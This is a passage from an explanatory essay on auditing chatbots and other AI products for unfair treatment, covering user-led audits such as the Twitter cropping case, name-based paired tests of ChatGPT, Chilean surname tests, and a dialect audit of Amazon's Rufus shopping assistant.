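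The questions also concern people described in the prompt, not the person typing. The fact that one group is underrepresented in university mathematics doesn't by itself justify a tutor in guessing which group a pupil belongs to, still less in assuming that the pupil is a beginner. In the fractions example, the relevant difference is what the two people already know, which the tutor can find out by asking.

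### The "CEO" search

Some requests, such as an image search for "CEO", do not show whether the user wants the world as it is or as it ought to be. Wang and colleagues left such requests out of their benchmarks because there is no agreed right answer to them.

A product manager in web search told Holstein and colleagues in the 2019 interviews that this search returned mostly images of white men, and that the team had experimented with ways to change that. The team then learned from user studies that many people were uncomfortable with the idea of the company "manipulating" search results and considered it unethical. The manager said that users saw image search as an objective window into society. The team itself thought it should show as many different types of images as possible, so that there was something for everyone.

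People can judge the same page of image results for chief executives by different standards. Researchers can measure how far the results depart from the real share of women or of white people among chief executives, but that measurement matters only to someone who thinks the results should match reality. Someone who wants an accurate sample of the web would compare the results with photographs on the web, which may show even less variety than there is among real chief executives. The team did not want the results to match either reality or the web.

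The case shows that a repair can seem unfair to the people it is meant to serve, depending on what they think the product is for. A team that measured only the diversity of its results would have counted the repair as a success.

The story does not establish that the original results were fair. It is one manager's summary of studies whose size and participants the paper does not give, so readers cannot tell whether "many users" were a majority or a vocal few, or whether women and non-white users felt the same as white men. The objection also seems to depend on a mistaken belief that the original results were untouched, when the company's ranking had already determined which photographs came first. If users had known that, they might have objected less, or they might have distrusted the original results too.

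Users may also dislike a hidden change more than a visible one. When someone translates the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which does not specify a gender, Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". A search engine could similarly let people choose between typical and varied results, but somebody at the company would still have to pick the default.

Some people who make such choices are uneasy about making them. A technical director who worked on general-purpose machine learning asked Holstein and colleagues, "am I in the position to define the future for society or not?"

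### Audits that users start themselves

Users sometimes examine a product's fairness without being asked. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour while using a product and then investigated it. They studied four of them closely, using discussion threads, news reports and earlier research. Such an audit typically starts when someone discovers a problem by accident and tells others. Together they propose and test explanations, and the company sometimes changes the product.

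In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a colleague with darker skin. Twitter's software, which cropped large pictures to fit the feed, displayed only the lighter-skinned man. The user swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Other people tried similar tests, and one put photographs of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the cause might be the colour of the men's ties, McConnell's being red and Obama's blue, but the preview still showed McConnell after the ties were swapped.

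Swapping the ties was a sound experiment because it changed one feature and kept the rest. Twitter had tested the cropping for bias before release and missed the problem. It responded by promising to rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control.

The other three cases had quite different outcomes.

| Case | What users suspected | Public attention | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
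| Twitter, 2019 | The same cropping software cut off women's heads but not men's | Little | No change to the product |
| Yelp, from 2011 | The site hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising | A great deal, including lawsuits | Nobody proved it, and the lawsuits failed |
| Booking.com | A hotel given the lowest mark on every item still scored 2.5 out of 10 | Little | Users proved it, and the site later lowered its minimum to 1 |

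The attention each case received did not match the strength of its evidence. Yelp's critics owned small businesses and had a forum where they could organise, whereas Booking.com's users could only complain in their hotel reviews. The people who started the two Twitter cases had similarly large followings, so Shen and colleagues could not explain why the cases fared so differently. They suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020.

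The researchers drew the 15 cases from their own knowledge and from searches of news and social media, so the list overrepresents audits that people noticed. Not all the users were ordinary, either. Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements was included because she first saw one beside her own name, but she was a professor who could then run a formal test.

### What companies do with the reports

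Researchers have since built tools to make such audits less dependent on luck. An early one, IndieLabel, helps people without technical training look for biases in a program that classifies text, then write a report for whoever can fix it. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a similar tool, *WeAudit*, for programs that generate images. It displays the results of two prompts side by side, shows users what others have found, and guides them through writing a report that others can discuss and check.

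Before building WeAudit, researchers watched 11 people test an image generator. One typed "An African man and his car", then changed the prompt to place the man in the US and in Africa to see whether the car changed. People found more when they drew on places they had lived or work they knew, but only one of the 11 did so without a suggestion from the researchers. Another 45 people then used WeAudit for three weeks, and 10 people who worked on generative AI in industry reviewed their reports. The reviewers found the reports useful and could imagine using the tool at work. This is encouraging, but a repaired product would be stronger evidence.

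Twelve practitioners from nine companies described their experience with audits that involve users in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), by Deng, Guo and colleagues. All had already involved users in testing, with methods ranging from single interviews to large crowdsourcing projects. They wanted to understand how people experienced a harm, find problems their own teams had missed, and collect evidence that would persuade colleagues to act.

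The teams had trouble finding people with the relevant background and guiding them without passing on the teams' blind spots. Their companies also worried about bad publicity, privacy and legal risk, and had little commercial reason to protect small groups of customers.

Combining the reports was also a problem, because a majority vote can hide the bias that an audit is meant to find. Suppose 100 people judge a chatbot's answer, and eight of them belong to the group it describes. Seven of those eight find the answer demeaning, as do five of the other 92. Only 12% of the panel objects, so a company that acts on majorities would do nothing.

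*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which AI agents suggest prompts to a human auditor, point out possible failures, draft the report and combine findings across sessions. This could save auditors a good deal of time, but it could also steer them towards harms that a language model already recognises, which would defeat much of the purpose of asking people.

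### Letting affected people write the test

In most of these audits, users report problems and the company decides what counts as fair. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to decide what counts as fair for a program that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The researchers had trained the program on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. Twelve of the participants had previously been approved for a loan.

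Sessions lasted about 95 minutes. Participants looked at the information the program used and said in their own words what fairness meant to them. They then saw eight existing metrics and used an interactive tool to choose one, combine several or invent their own. If the tool could not express an idea, a researcher programmed it on the spot. Each person also set the most unfairness they would accept, and most chose between 0% and 20%.

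The 18 participants produced 47 criteria.

| Type of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 |
| A combination of existing metrics | 8 |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 |
| A rule about how the program may decide | 18 |

The largest group of criteria concerned the decision process, which metrics such as demographic parity do not measure. One participant wanted the program to use credit history and savings, give credit history the most weight, and give no weight to gender or age. Participants also sought to protect people not covered by the usual metrics. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, 13 applied it to a characteristic that is not legally protected, such as having an unskilled job.

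Some of them wanted the program never to receive information about gender, while others would allow it as long as it had no influence. The difference matters for audits, because an auditor who has no record of gender cannot easily check whether men and women get different results.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that studying only 18 people and one type of decision limits how far their findings generalise. Explaining existing metrics to participants may also have influenced their choices, although the researchers presented the metrics only as examples. Credit scoring is also a relatively easy case, because the program was simple enough for a researcher to read off the weight it gave to each fact about an applicant. A chatbot has no single setting for gender, which it may infer from a name or a turn of phrase, so a rule about the process would be much harder to check.

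### Objections to relying on users

One objection is that the people who report problems do not represent everyone affected. Reporting takes spare time, confidence and usually an audience, and someone who gave up on a tutor after a week is unlikely to do it. Defenders of user reports can reply that a report only has to show that a problem exists. If anyone can repeat the test and get the same result, it hardly matters how typical the first person was. The company can then test a proper sample to find out how common the problem is. Many practitioners wanted help with this step. In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, 62% of the respondents who were asked said that a tool for finding other instances of a reported issue would be at least "very" useful. The reply does not cover harms that nobody reports, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence of fairness.

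Another problem is that companies get valuable testing for free, often from the people their products treat worst, who may have to look at demeaning pictures of themselves to do it. The obvious answer is to pay them. Participants in the credit study each received a voucher worth about $20, and in 2021 Twitter ran a "bias bounty" that invited people to look for biases in its cropping software. But payment may also attract people who know little about the harm in question, and the practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed struggled with both recruitment and incentives. One of the education specialists proposed leaving the data analysis to experts, because teachers and pupils would otherwise have to spend a lot of time and resources on it.

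The hardest objection is that users will reach conflicting verdicts, as they did over the "CEO" pictures and the use of gender in credit scoring. Some of these conflicts are about facts, and a test can settle them, as swapping the ties did. Others are about values, and more reports will not resolve them. But experts disagree about values too, and their disagreement is just less visible when a company's staff choose a metric among themselves. A company can at least report each group's verdicts separately instead of averaging them, and say which standard it chose and why. In the fractions example, a school might reasonably spend the extra hour on the beginner even if the expert has a reasonable complaint.

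## Does a chatbot treat people differently according to who they seem to be?

Companies rarely give a chatbot a record of its user's sex or race, but it often has the user's first name, which can suggest both. An auditor can send the same request under different names and compare the answers. Social scientists used this method, called a paired test, on people long before anyone tried it on chatbots.

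In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of made-up job applications. The callback rate was 50% higher for applicants with white-sounding names, such as Emily or Greg, than for those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha or Jamal.

With a chatbot, the test works like this:

1. Choose a request that people really make, such as help with a cover letter.
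2. Choose two sets of names, each typical of one group.
3. Send the request once under a name from each set and keep every other word the same.
4. Repeat this with many requests and names, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time.
5. Check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

If they do, the cause must be the name or something that comes with it, because nothing else changed.

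The fifth step is harder for chatbots than in audits of employers. An employer either calls back or doesn't, but two pages of career advice can differ from each other in hundreds of ways, most of them harmless. Auditors also usually test only the first message. They can't replay a stored conversation under a new name, because if the chatbot's first answers differ, two real users would reply differently.

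### The user's name in ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at OpenAI, was the first large test of this kind on real requests. It examined first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person using the system, such as whether Lakisha gets the same help as Emily when she asks a chatbot to improve her résumé. Earlier research had mostly studied third-person fairness, such as whether a chatbot treats the two women fairly when an employer asks it to rank them. But people may well use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

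At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Its Memory feature could save the name from an earlier conversation, and users could enter it in a profile called Custom Instructions.

The researchers used a language model to sort requests from paying ChatGPT users into 66 common tasks, such as debugging code and writing a story. The tasks belonged to nine domains, including education, employment, health and travel, and covered about 30% of all requests. The final test used 1.1 million requests, all in English. One set of 30 first names signalled gender, and another 320 names signalled both gender and one of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white). The researchers tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and used another copy of GPT-4o as the judge model to compare the answers.

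The judge produced three measures. For **quality**, it scored answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. For **net harmful stereotypes**, it assessed whether giving one answer in a pair to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. For **axes of difference**, it looked for any pattern, harmful or not, that distinguished the two sets of answers. It read seven requests at a time, with both answers to each, and described each recurring difference in at most six words, such as "uses simpler language". The researchers merged duplicates, had the judge check each remaining description against the whole set, and kept the differences that were statistically significant.

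### How the net rate removes chance differences

One user asked for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A chatbot that ignored names and picked one of the two meanings at random would sometimes suggest nursery projects to a woman and circuits to a man, which would look like a stereotype.

To deal with this, Eloundou and colleagues subtract the reverse cases. For a request *x*, let *h*<sub>F</sub>(*x*) be the share of pairs in which the answers follow the stereotype, and *h*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) the share in which they are the other way round. The net rate for that request is

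*h*(*x*) = *h*<sub>F</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>R</sub>(*x*)

and the score for a model is the average of *h*(*x*) over all requests.

Suppose the chatbot gives the education answer to a share *a* of women and a share *b* of men. A pair follows the stereotype with probability *a*(1 − *b*) and reverses it with probability *b*(1 − *a*). Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves *a* − *b*, the effect of the name. The numbers below are invented.

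| | Women who get the education answer | Men who get it | Pairs that follow the stereotype | Pairs that reverse it | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name has no effect | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| The name has some effect | 60% | 40% | 36% | 16% | 20% |

An auditor who counted only the pairs that follow the stereotype would accuse the first chatbot of stereotyping a quarter of the time.

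Because of the subtraction, and because the score is an average over requests, a bias in one task could cancel the opposite bias in another. This probably made little difference here, since the researchers rarely saw requests where the answers ran against the stereotype. Across the 66 tasks, the reverse rate was only about a tenth of the forward rate, which also means chance explains little of what the judge flagged.

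### What the test found

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate varied widely by task and was highest where the model had the most freedom. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% when writing stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. In the quality test of GPT-4o mini, the judge found no significant differences by gender or race.

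The test had to be large because the effect is so small. If one pair in a thousand contains a stereotype, an auditor who tries 500 requests will find none about 60% of the time.

Eloundou and colleagues then compared four of the models with earlier versions from before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers. On 19 tasks, mostly chosen because they showed bias, the finished models had stereotype rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower. One user had typed "What is 44:4". The earlier version of GPT-4o mini answered that this was a ratio of adults to infants when the user was named Melissa, and that it had to do with chromosomes in genetic algorithms when the user was named Anthony. The finished model answered that 44 divided by 4 is 11 for both names.

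Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the user's name was in ChatGPT's Memory as when it was in Custom Instructions, though the two methods mostly identified the same tasks. This fits Neumann and colleagues' finding that a model may respond differently to the same fact about a user depending on where it appears.

The differences were slight. When two answers were compared, the one written for the female name used simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Stories for female names were also more likely to have a main character with female pronouns (52.7%). Whether the difference in stories is a fault depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a bedtime story may like a main character who resembles them.

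The 0.1% figure is reassuring about most chats, but it is an average that includes many requests, such as sums, that leave little room for a stereotype. People who mainly use a chatbot for stories or career advice face a higher rate, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a rare bias reaches many people. OpenAI tested its own product on private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly. However, the researchers published the instructions that pass a user's profile to the model, so others can run a similar test on public collections of chats.

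### Can a language model judge the answers?

The stereotype scores depend on how accurate the judge is. In early trials, the researchers told it which answer had gone to the woman and which to the man, and it rated nearly every difference as harmful. It often did the same when they swapped the labels. They then hid the labels, so the judge had to infer which answer a stereotype would match to the woman and which to the man. They also showed it each pair in both orders, in case it was biased towards the first answer.

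To check the result, they asked people recruited online to rate some of the same pairs. The table gives the correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship.

| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Stereotypes, Asian and white names | 0.75 |
| Stereotypes, Black and white names | 0.67 |
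| Stereotypes, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 |
| Which answer is more technical | 0.67 |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 |

The results on gender are therefore much more trustworthy than those on race. The judge gave racial stereotypes lower scores than gender stereotypes in most domains, with travel the main exception (a chatbot might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name). That could mean the models had less racial bias, or that the judge missed stereotypes people would have objected to. Even the 0.86 is a little high, because it comes from 50 pairs that the researchers picked to cover the full range of ratings, and clear cases are easier to agree about than the faint differences found in most real chats.

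A judge from another company did not solve the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people about as often as GPT-4o did on gender, and no more often on Hispanic names. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with people much more on Hispanic names (0.69), but slightly less on gender and no more on Black names. An auditor needs to validate the judge separately for each comparison, since a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another.

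Some auditors don't use a judge model. In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) tested three models that libraries could run themselves by having them answer emails to a librarian. The signatures suggested two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the sender's group from the words of the reply. If a classifier does no better than chance, it has detected no systematic difference in wording. The researchers found no compelling evidence of a difference by race. They found one minor difference by sex, which came from the greeting and appeared in only one model.

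Human librarians did less well in a 2006 audit that the paper describes. They gave less complete and less courteous replies to enquiries with African American or Arab-sounding names. But the classifier test is narrow, because it can detect a harmless "Dear Ms Chen" and miss an error in one of two similarly worded replies.

### The measure in OpenAI's later reports

OpenAI still uses a version of its test. The system card (safety report) for GPT-5.5 gives these scores for the difference in harmful stereotypes between male and female names.

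| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two, so the scores show no clear trend.

The test has changed since 2024. The user now opens by giving a name ("Hi, I'm Ashley"), the chatbot greets them, and then the user makes the request. OpenAI selected the 600 or so requests because they had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. It considers them about ten times harder than ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten. GPT-5.5 therefore scored about 11% before the division.

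Taken literally, an estimate of about 1% for ordinary chats is at least ten times the figure from 2024. GPT-4o is still the judge, but the requests, the way the model is given the name and the scaling are all different, so the increase is not good evidence that the models got worse. The choice of requests could also make newer models look better than they are, since they may be biased on different requests from the ones where GPT-4o mini was biased in 2024.

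OpenAI included the same test in its card for GPT-5.6. The safety overview at the start of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the seven points OpenAI considers most important about the launch, and none is about treating people differently by sex or race.

### Names, writing style and stated identity

A chatbot can form an impression of its user from more than a name. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) propose a common framework for first-person tests, which they call situated interaction auditing. They sort user cues into three kinds.

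| Kind of cue | Examples | A difficulty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Names and other surface markers | A surname, the name of a neighbourhood | They often signal ethnicity and class together |
| Writing style and dialect | Grammar, formality, Chilean slang | Changing the cue means changing the request's wording |
| Stated identity | "I am gay", "I go to church" | The statement may be relevant to the request |

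The third difficulty is that a detail that reveals someone's social position can also be a good reason to give them a different answer, as when someone asking for career advice mentions being a vice-president at a consulting firm.

The framework has five design principles. Every version of a request should ask for the same thing. The cues should be ones that people really use, which gives the test ecological validity. Auditors should try cues both separately and in combination, because the effect of two together may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The test should resemble real use and, where possible, continue beyond the first exchange. Auditors should measure several outcomes, chosen before they see the answers.

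The first two principles conflict. People from different backgrounds phrase the same request differently, so holding the wording fixed makes a test less realistic, but if the wording varies, auditors can no longer be sure what caused a difference in the chatbot's responses. Abeliuk and colleagues do not resolve this conflict, and ask auditors to say which principle they have given up.

They also group the outcomes into five kinds:

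- **Lexical quality**, such as the range of vocabulary and the complexity of sentences.
- **Stance and framing**, such as how positive or tentative the answer is.
- **Content coverage**, meaning which information the answer includes or leaves out.
- **Factual consistency**, meaning whether the stated facts change with the user.
- **Scalar outcomes**, meaning numbers that an auditor can compare directly, such as a recommended salary.

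OpenAI's quality and stereotype scores would have missed some of these, because a salary suggestion could be clear, polite and free of obvious stereotypes and still be lower for women.

### The Chilean test

Abeliuk and colleagues tried part of the framework in Chile, where surnames can indicate social class. They paired 59 surnames, drawn from the highest- and lowest-status groups in earlier research, with male and female first names to make 118 profiles. Each request began with "My name is" and the name, then asked in Spanish for advice in one of nine domains, such as health, law or employment. They sent the requests to GPT-4o mini, Qwen-2.5-7B and the newer Qwen-3.6-27B.

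Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest were in employment advice. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to people with high-status surnames, by 0.48 standard deviations. It used more hedges ("perhaps") and more boosters ("definitely") when writing to people with low-status surnames, and the researchers thought this mixture might sound patronising.

Qwen-2.5's employment advice, by contrast, was 0.37 standard deviations more positive for people with low-status surnames. Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

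The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. With nine domains, three models and, say, eight measures, about 11 of the 216 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Some of the weaker effects, such as the extra hedges, could be due to luck. The difference in positivity is harder to dismiss because it passed a 0.1% threshold in both GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5, and luck would produce a result that strong in only about one in five such studies.

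Here too, judge models did some of the scoring. In a check on 198 of GPT-4o mini's answers, their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Four of the five human raters were among the paper's authors, and nobody checked the judges' ratings of the Qwen models' answers. The differences in tone were measured with a sentiment program and word lists, so they do not depend on the judges.

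The reversal matters for any company that changes the model behind its product. An audit of GPT-4o mini would mislead the company about which group Qwen-2.5 favours. If the company had corrected for the bias by instructing the chatbot to be warmer to one group, keeping that instruction after switching models would also be a mistake.

### When different cues give different answers

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives women more warnings than men when they ask about changing careers. The auditor tries three ways of signalling the user's sex. When the signal is a first name, women get 0.1 more warnings per answer than men. When users state their sex, women get 1.2 more. When the chatbot has to infer it from earlier messages, women get 0.5 fewer. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. An auditor who tried only one of these signals could report no bias,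 a bias against women or a bias against men.

Two papers from 2026 found that this is a real problem. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compared several cues for the same demographic groups. Different cues for the same group shifted a model's answers in only moderately similar ways, and the size and direction of the estimated gap between groups depended on the cue.

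*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue, including earlier chats. The differences between groups depended on the cue, as in the other paper, and highly explicit cues produced the most bias. Average answers for a group were strongly correlated across cues. This doesn't conflict with the other paper's finding, because answers to the same request can have a lot in common whoever asks, and a fairness audit is about the small part that varies.

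That last result is a problem for auditors, because the most explicit cues may also be the least natural. People rarely state their race when they ask about their CV, for example. Abeliuk and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that naming a characteristic such as race can trigger a model's safeguards and hide how it normally behaves. Explicit cues might therefore exaggerate a bias in one model and conceal it in another.

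Implicit cues can also be unreliable. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Abeliuk and colleagues, found that models have trouble inferring who someone is from realistic chat histories, and that the topic of conversation can act as a stand-in for the person's group. A chatbot might then treat a man who asks about childcare as it treats many women.

OpenAI's finding of equal quality applies to first names. In an earlier experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which Eloundou and colleagues cite, GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when a short profile described the user as less educated or less proficient in English. The two results are compatible because a name like Emily or Greg gives little information about a person's schooling.

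The conclusion can also depend on which outcome is measured. Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025), as Abeliuk and colleagues report, told models about the user, then gave them a standard knowledge test and asked them for advice on what salary to request. They found bias in the salary advice but not on the knowledge test.

An auditor could combine several cues by weighting each gap by how often the cue occurs. If a share *w*<sub>*c*</sub> of users reveal their sex through cue *c*, and that cue produces a gap *g*<sub>*c*</sub>, the overall gap is the sum of *w*<sub>*c*</sub>*g*<sub>*c*</sub>. In the careers example, if 60% of users reveal it by name, 10% by stating it and 30% through earlier messages, the sum is 0.06 + 0.12 − 0.15, or 0.03 warnings. The total is small because the gaps nearly cancel out, but women who state their sex still get 1.2 more warnings than men who do. It is better to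 report the gap for each cue, and to start with the cues that the product actually receives. Names are a sensible place to start for a chatbot that remembers them, but writing style probably matters more for one that people use without an account. Outsiders have already tested a shopping assistant by varying the dialect.

### Two names for the same group

Even the results of a test that uses only names can depend on which names the auditor picks. A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Emily may be a single token, while the same model splits Emilee into "Emi" and "lee".

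In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter records against the vocabularies of 12 language models. Among the more common names with a clear link to one group, 47.2% of those typical of white people were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 17.6% of those typical of Black people. The figures were 49.8% for male names and 25.7% for female names. The names' frequency and length explained only part of these gaps.

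The researchers then matched 200 pairs of names on group, frequency, length and other features, so that the main remaining difference within each pair was whether the name was a single token or split into several. Inside three models, the two kinds of name were linked to different evaluations in contexts such as hiring and lending, for example in how readily words like "excellent" came up. The matching could not account for how often each name had appeared in the models' training data, so the split may reflect a name's rarity in that data rather than cause the different evaluations.

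An auditor who compares Emily with Lakisha may be measuring both what the model associates with each group and how much it learned about each name in training. A user who gets worse advice has reason to complain either way, but the company needs to know the cause. A Black user called Michelle might be affected by the group associations even though her name is common, while a white user called Emilee might be affected only because her name is rare. Auditors could help to separate the two effects by using many names for each group and checking whether the rare ones account for most of the gap.

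## How can an outsider test a finished chatbot?

People outside a company usually cannot see a chatbot's code, standing instructions or records of past conversations, so they can only type questions and read the answers. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, showed that this can be enough to find a serious fault. They audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to see whether it gave worse answers to questions in some dialects of English than in others. Users have to write in some dialect even if they never tell the chatbot their names.

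### Why earlier tests could not be reused

Hofmann and colleagues had already found dialect bias in language models in a 2024 test. They gave models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard American English, the variety used in schools and offices. The models associated the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more crime.

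Harvey and colleagues point out that these pairs differed in more than dialect. Crowdworkers had translated real tweets into standard English and were told to spell out abbreviations, correct the punctuation and delete emoticons, which also made the translations more formal. They were also supposed to keep nearly all the swear words, but in over 10% of cases the original contained more than the translation. Language models tend to respond to abusive text with abusive text, so a harsh response could be due to the dialect, the informality or the swearing.

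The tweets also had little to do with what people ask chatbots. Some tests told the model that the writer of a tweet had committed a crime, then asked it to choose between life in prison and the death penalty. An invented scenario like this may reveal what a model associates with a dialect, but it can't show whether a chatbot will answer a customer who asks in that dialect if a jacket is machine washable.

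### From 30 questions to 720 prompts

The audit had five steps: choose a target, collect realistic prompts, rewrite them in several dialects, collect the responses and rate them.

Harvey and colleagues chose Rufus partly because Amazon had built a language model specially for it, so researchers could learn little about its behaviour from tests of other companies' models. Rufus also looked things up in Amazon's product catalogue and customer reviews. To test the model and these lookups together, the researchers typed their questions into the mobile app by hand. They used a new account and cleared the chat history after each question.

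They took 30 questions from Amazon's own announcements, which included both suggested questions and ones shoppers had been asking. These ranged from "What do I need to make a souffle?" to "Where is my order?" A company's own examples make an easy test that its product should pass, but they leave out uses the company didn't think of. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of shopping advice from ChatGPT and Google, instead used 2,528 real requests from public sets of chatbot conversations.

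Harvey and colleagues rewrote their questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. Asking native speakers to write the prompts would have been better but slower and more expensive. Language models could also have rewritten the questions, but they tend to exaggerate dialects.

They also made each version less formal in three steps, putting it in lower case, then removing the punctuation, then adding typing errors. With six dialects (including the standard one) and four levels of formality, the 30 questions became 720 prompts.

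The researchers sent each prompt once because Rufus consistently gave the same response when they repeated one. Sending each prompt only once would be risky with many current products. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 questions three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Some answers to the same question called a product the best and others did not. This happened for 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service.

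Harvey and colleagues rated a response *unsure* if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked some information. They rated a response *incorrect* if it was factually wrong or, for a question about a particular product, if it did not point to relevant text on the product's page. When a typing error turned "OLED" into "Olde", for example, Rufus said that Olde TVs were known for their vintage look. These measures suit a shopping assistant, but a tutor may be right to refuse to answer directly if its makers don't want it to give away solutions.

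The researchers compared each dialect with standard English using paired t-tests, which examine the differences between matched prompts. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, a precaution missing from the Chilean surname test. Rufus gave significantly more unsure answers to prompts in Indian and Singaporean English, and significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in those two dialects and African American English. Analysis of variance, which compares several groups at once, showed that the results also varied across combinations of dialect and formality. Rufus did worst when a prompt combined a minority dialect with typing errors.

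### "This jacket machine washable?"

Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", which linguists call the zero copula. Six of the 30 questions were about a particular product, and these six gave 144 prompts across all the dialects and levels of formality.

| | Prompts | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| With the verb ("Is this jacket machine washable?") | 108 | 6 (6%) |
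| Without it ("This jacket machine washable?") | 36 | 25 (69%) |

In those 25 cases, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering the question. The exact percentage is uncertain because the 36 prompts are variations on at most six questions, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

An average score would have hidden this failure. The 25 errors are only 3.5% of the 720 prompts. Even a separate average for each dialect could mislead. If the verb is missing from a share *q* of product questions, the overall error rate is

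(1 − *q*) × 6% + *q* × 69%

When one question in ten lacks the verb, the overall failure rate is about 12%. Rufus would be handling nine questions in ten normally and failing at most of the rest, but an auditor who saw only the totals, 12% for this dialect and 6% for another, might conclude that it was slightly worse at understanding the first dialect in general.

Knowing which construction causes the errors also makes them easier to fix. Engineers can reproduce the fault, train the system on questions without the verb and check whether the errors disappear. With only an average, they would know that the system had a problem with African American English but not where to start.

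Later work suggests that a few constructions can cause much of the harm in other systems too. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, gave three language models multiple-choice questions and changed one grammatical rule at a time. They looked closely at dropping "to be", using "y'all" for "you", and using "it" for "there" (as in "it's a shop nearby"). Each alone accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy the models lost on the questions it affected. Many of the harmful rules occur in several dialects, so one repair could help several groups of users. However, the models were small or are now old, and the researchers did not test such a repair.

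### How realistic is the rewriting?

Multi-VALUE applies a grammatical rule every time if the feature is obligatory in a dialect, 60% of the time if it is moderately common and 30% of the time if it is rare. It draws on eWAVE, a database that lists many more features for some dialects than for others. Many of the Chicano English prompts were therefore identical to the standard ones, so finding no significant difference for that dialect is weak evidence that Rufus serves Chicano English speakers equally well. Some Appalachian prompts had so many changes that Harvey and colleagues replaced them with newly generated ones.

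Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, criticise the eWAVE database itself. They asked linguists who were native speakers to rate how common each feature was, and the ratings matched eWAVE's for only 34% of features. Applying the rules directly produced exaggerated and sometimes archaic text, such as "thou" from an Irish user. The database also covers only grammar, so the rules would not change "linen closet" to "hot press", which an Irish speaker might say.

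This criticism weakens the comparisons between whole dialects more than it weakens the finding about the missing verb. An unnatural prompt might confuse Rufus for reasons that would never affect a real customer, but leaving out "to be" is a well-documented habit, and the rest of the sentence is ordinary. Unrealistic text may also understate the problem. Pan and colleagues cite research in which models lost more accuracy on African American English written by people than on text from Multi-VALUE.

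Harvey and colleagues note that their audit shows bias against text in a dialect, not against the people who speak it. It doesn't measure how often real speakers of different dialects succeed with a chatbot, since they may write differently when they talk to a machine.

### Testing a copy instead

Typing 720 questions by hand takes a long time. In a copy audit, the auditor instead builds a stand-in for the product from a publicly available language model and a system prompt, then uses a program to send it the questions.

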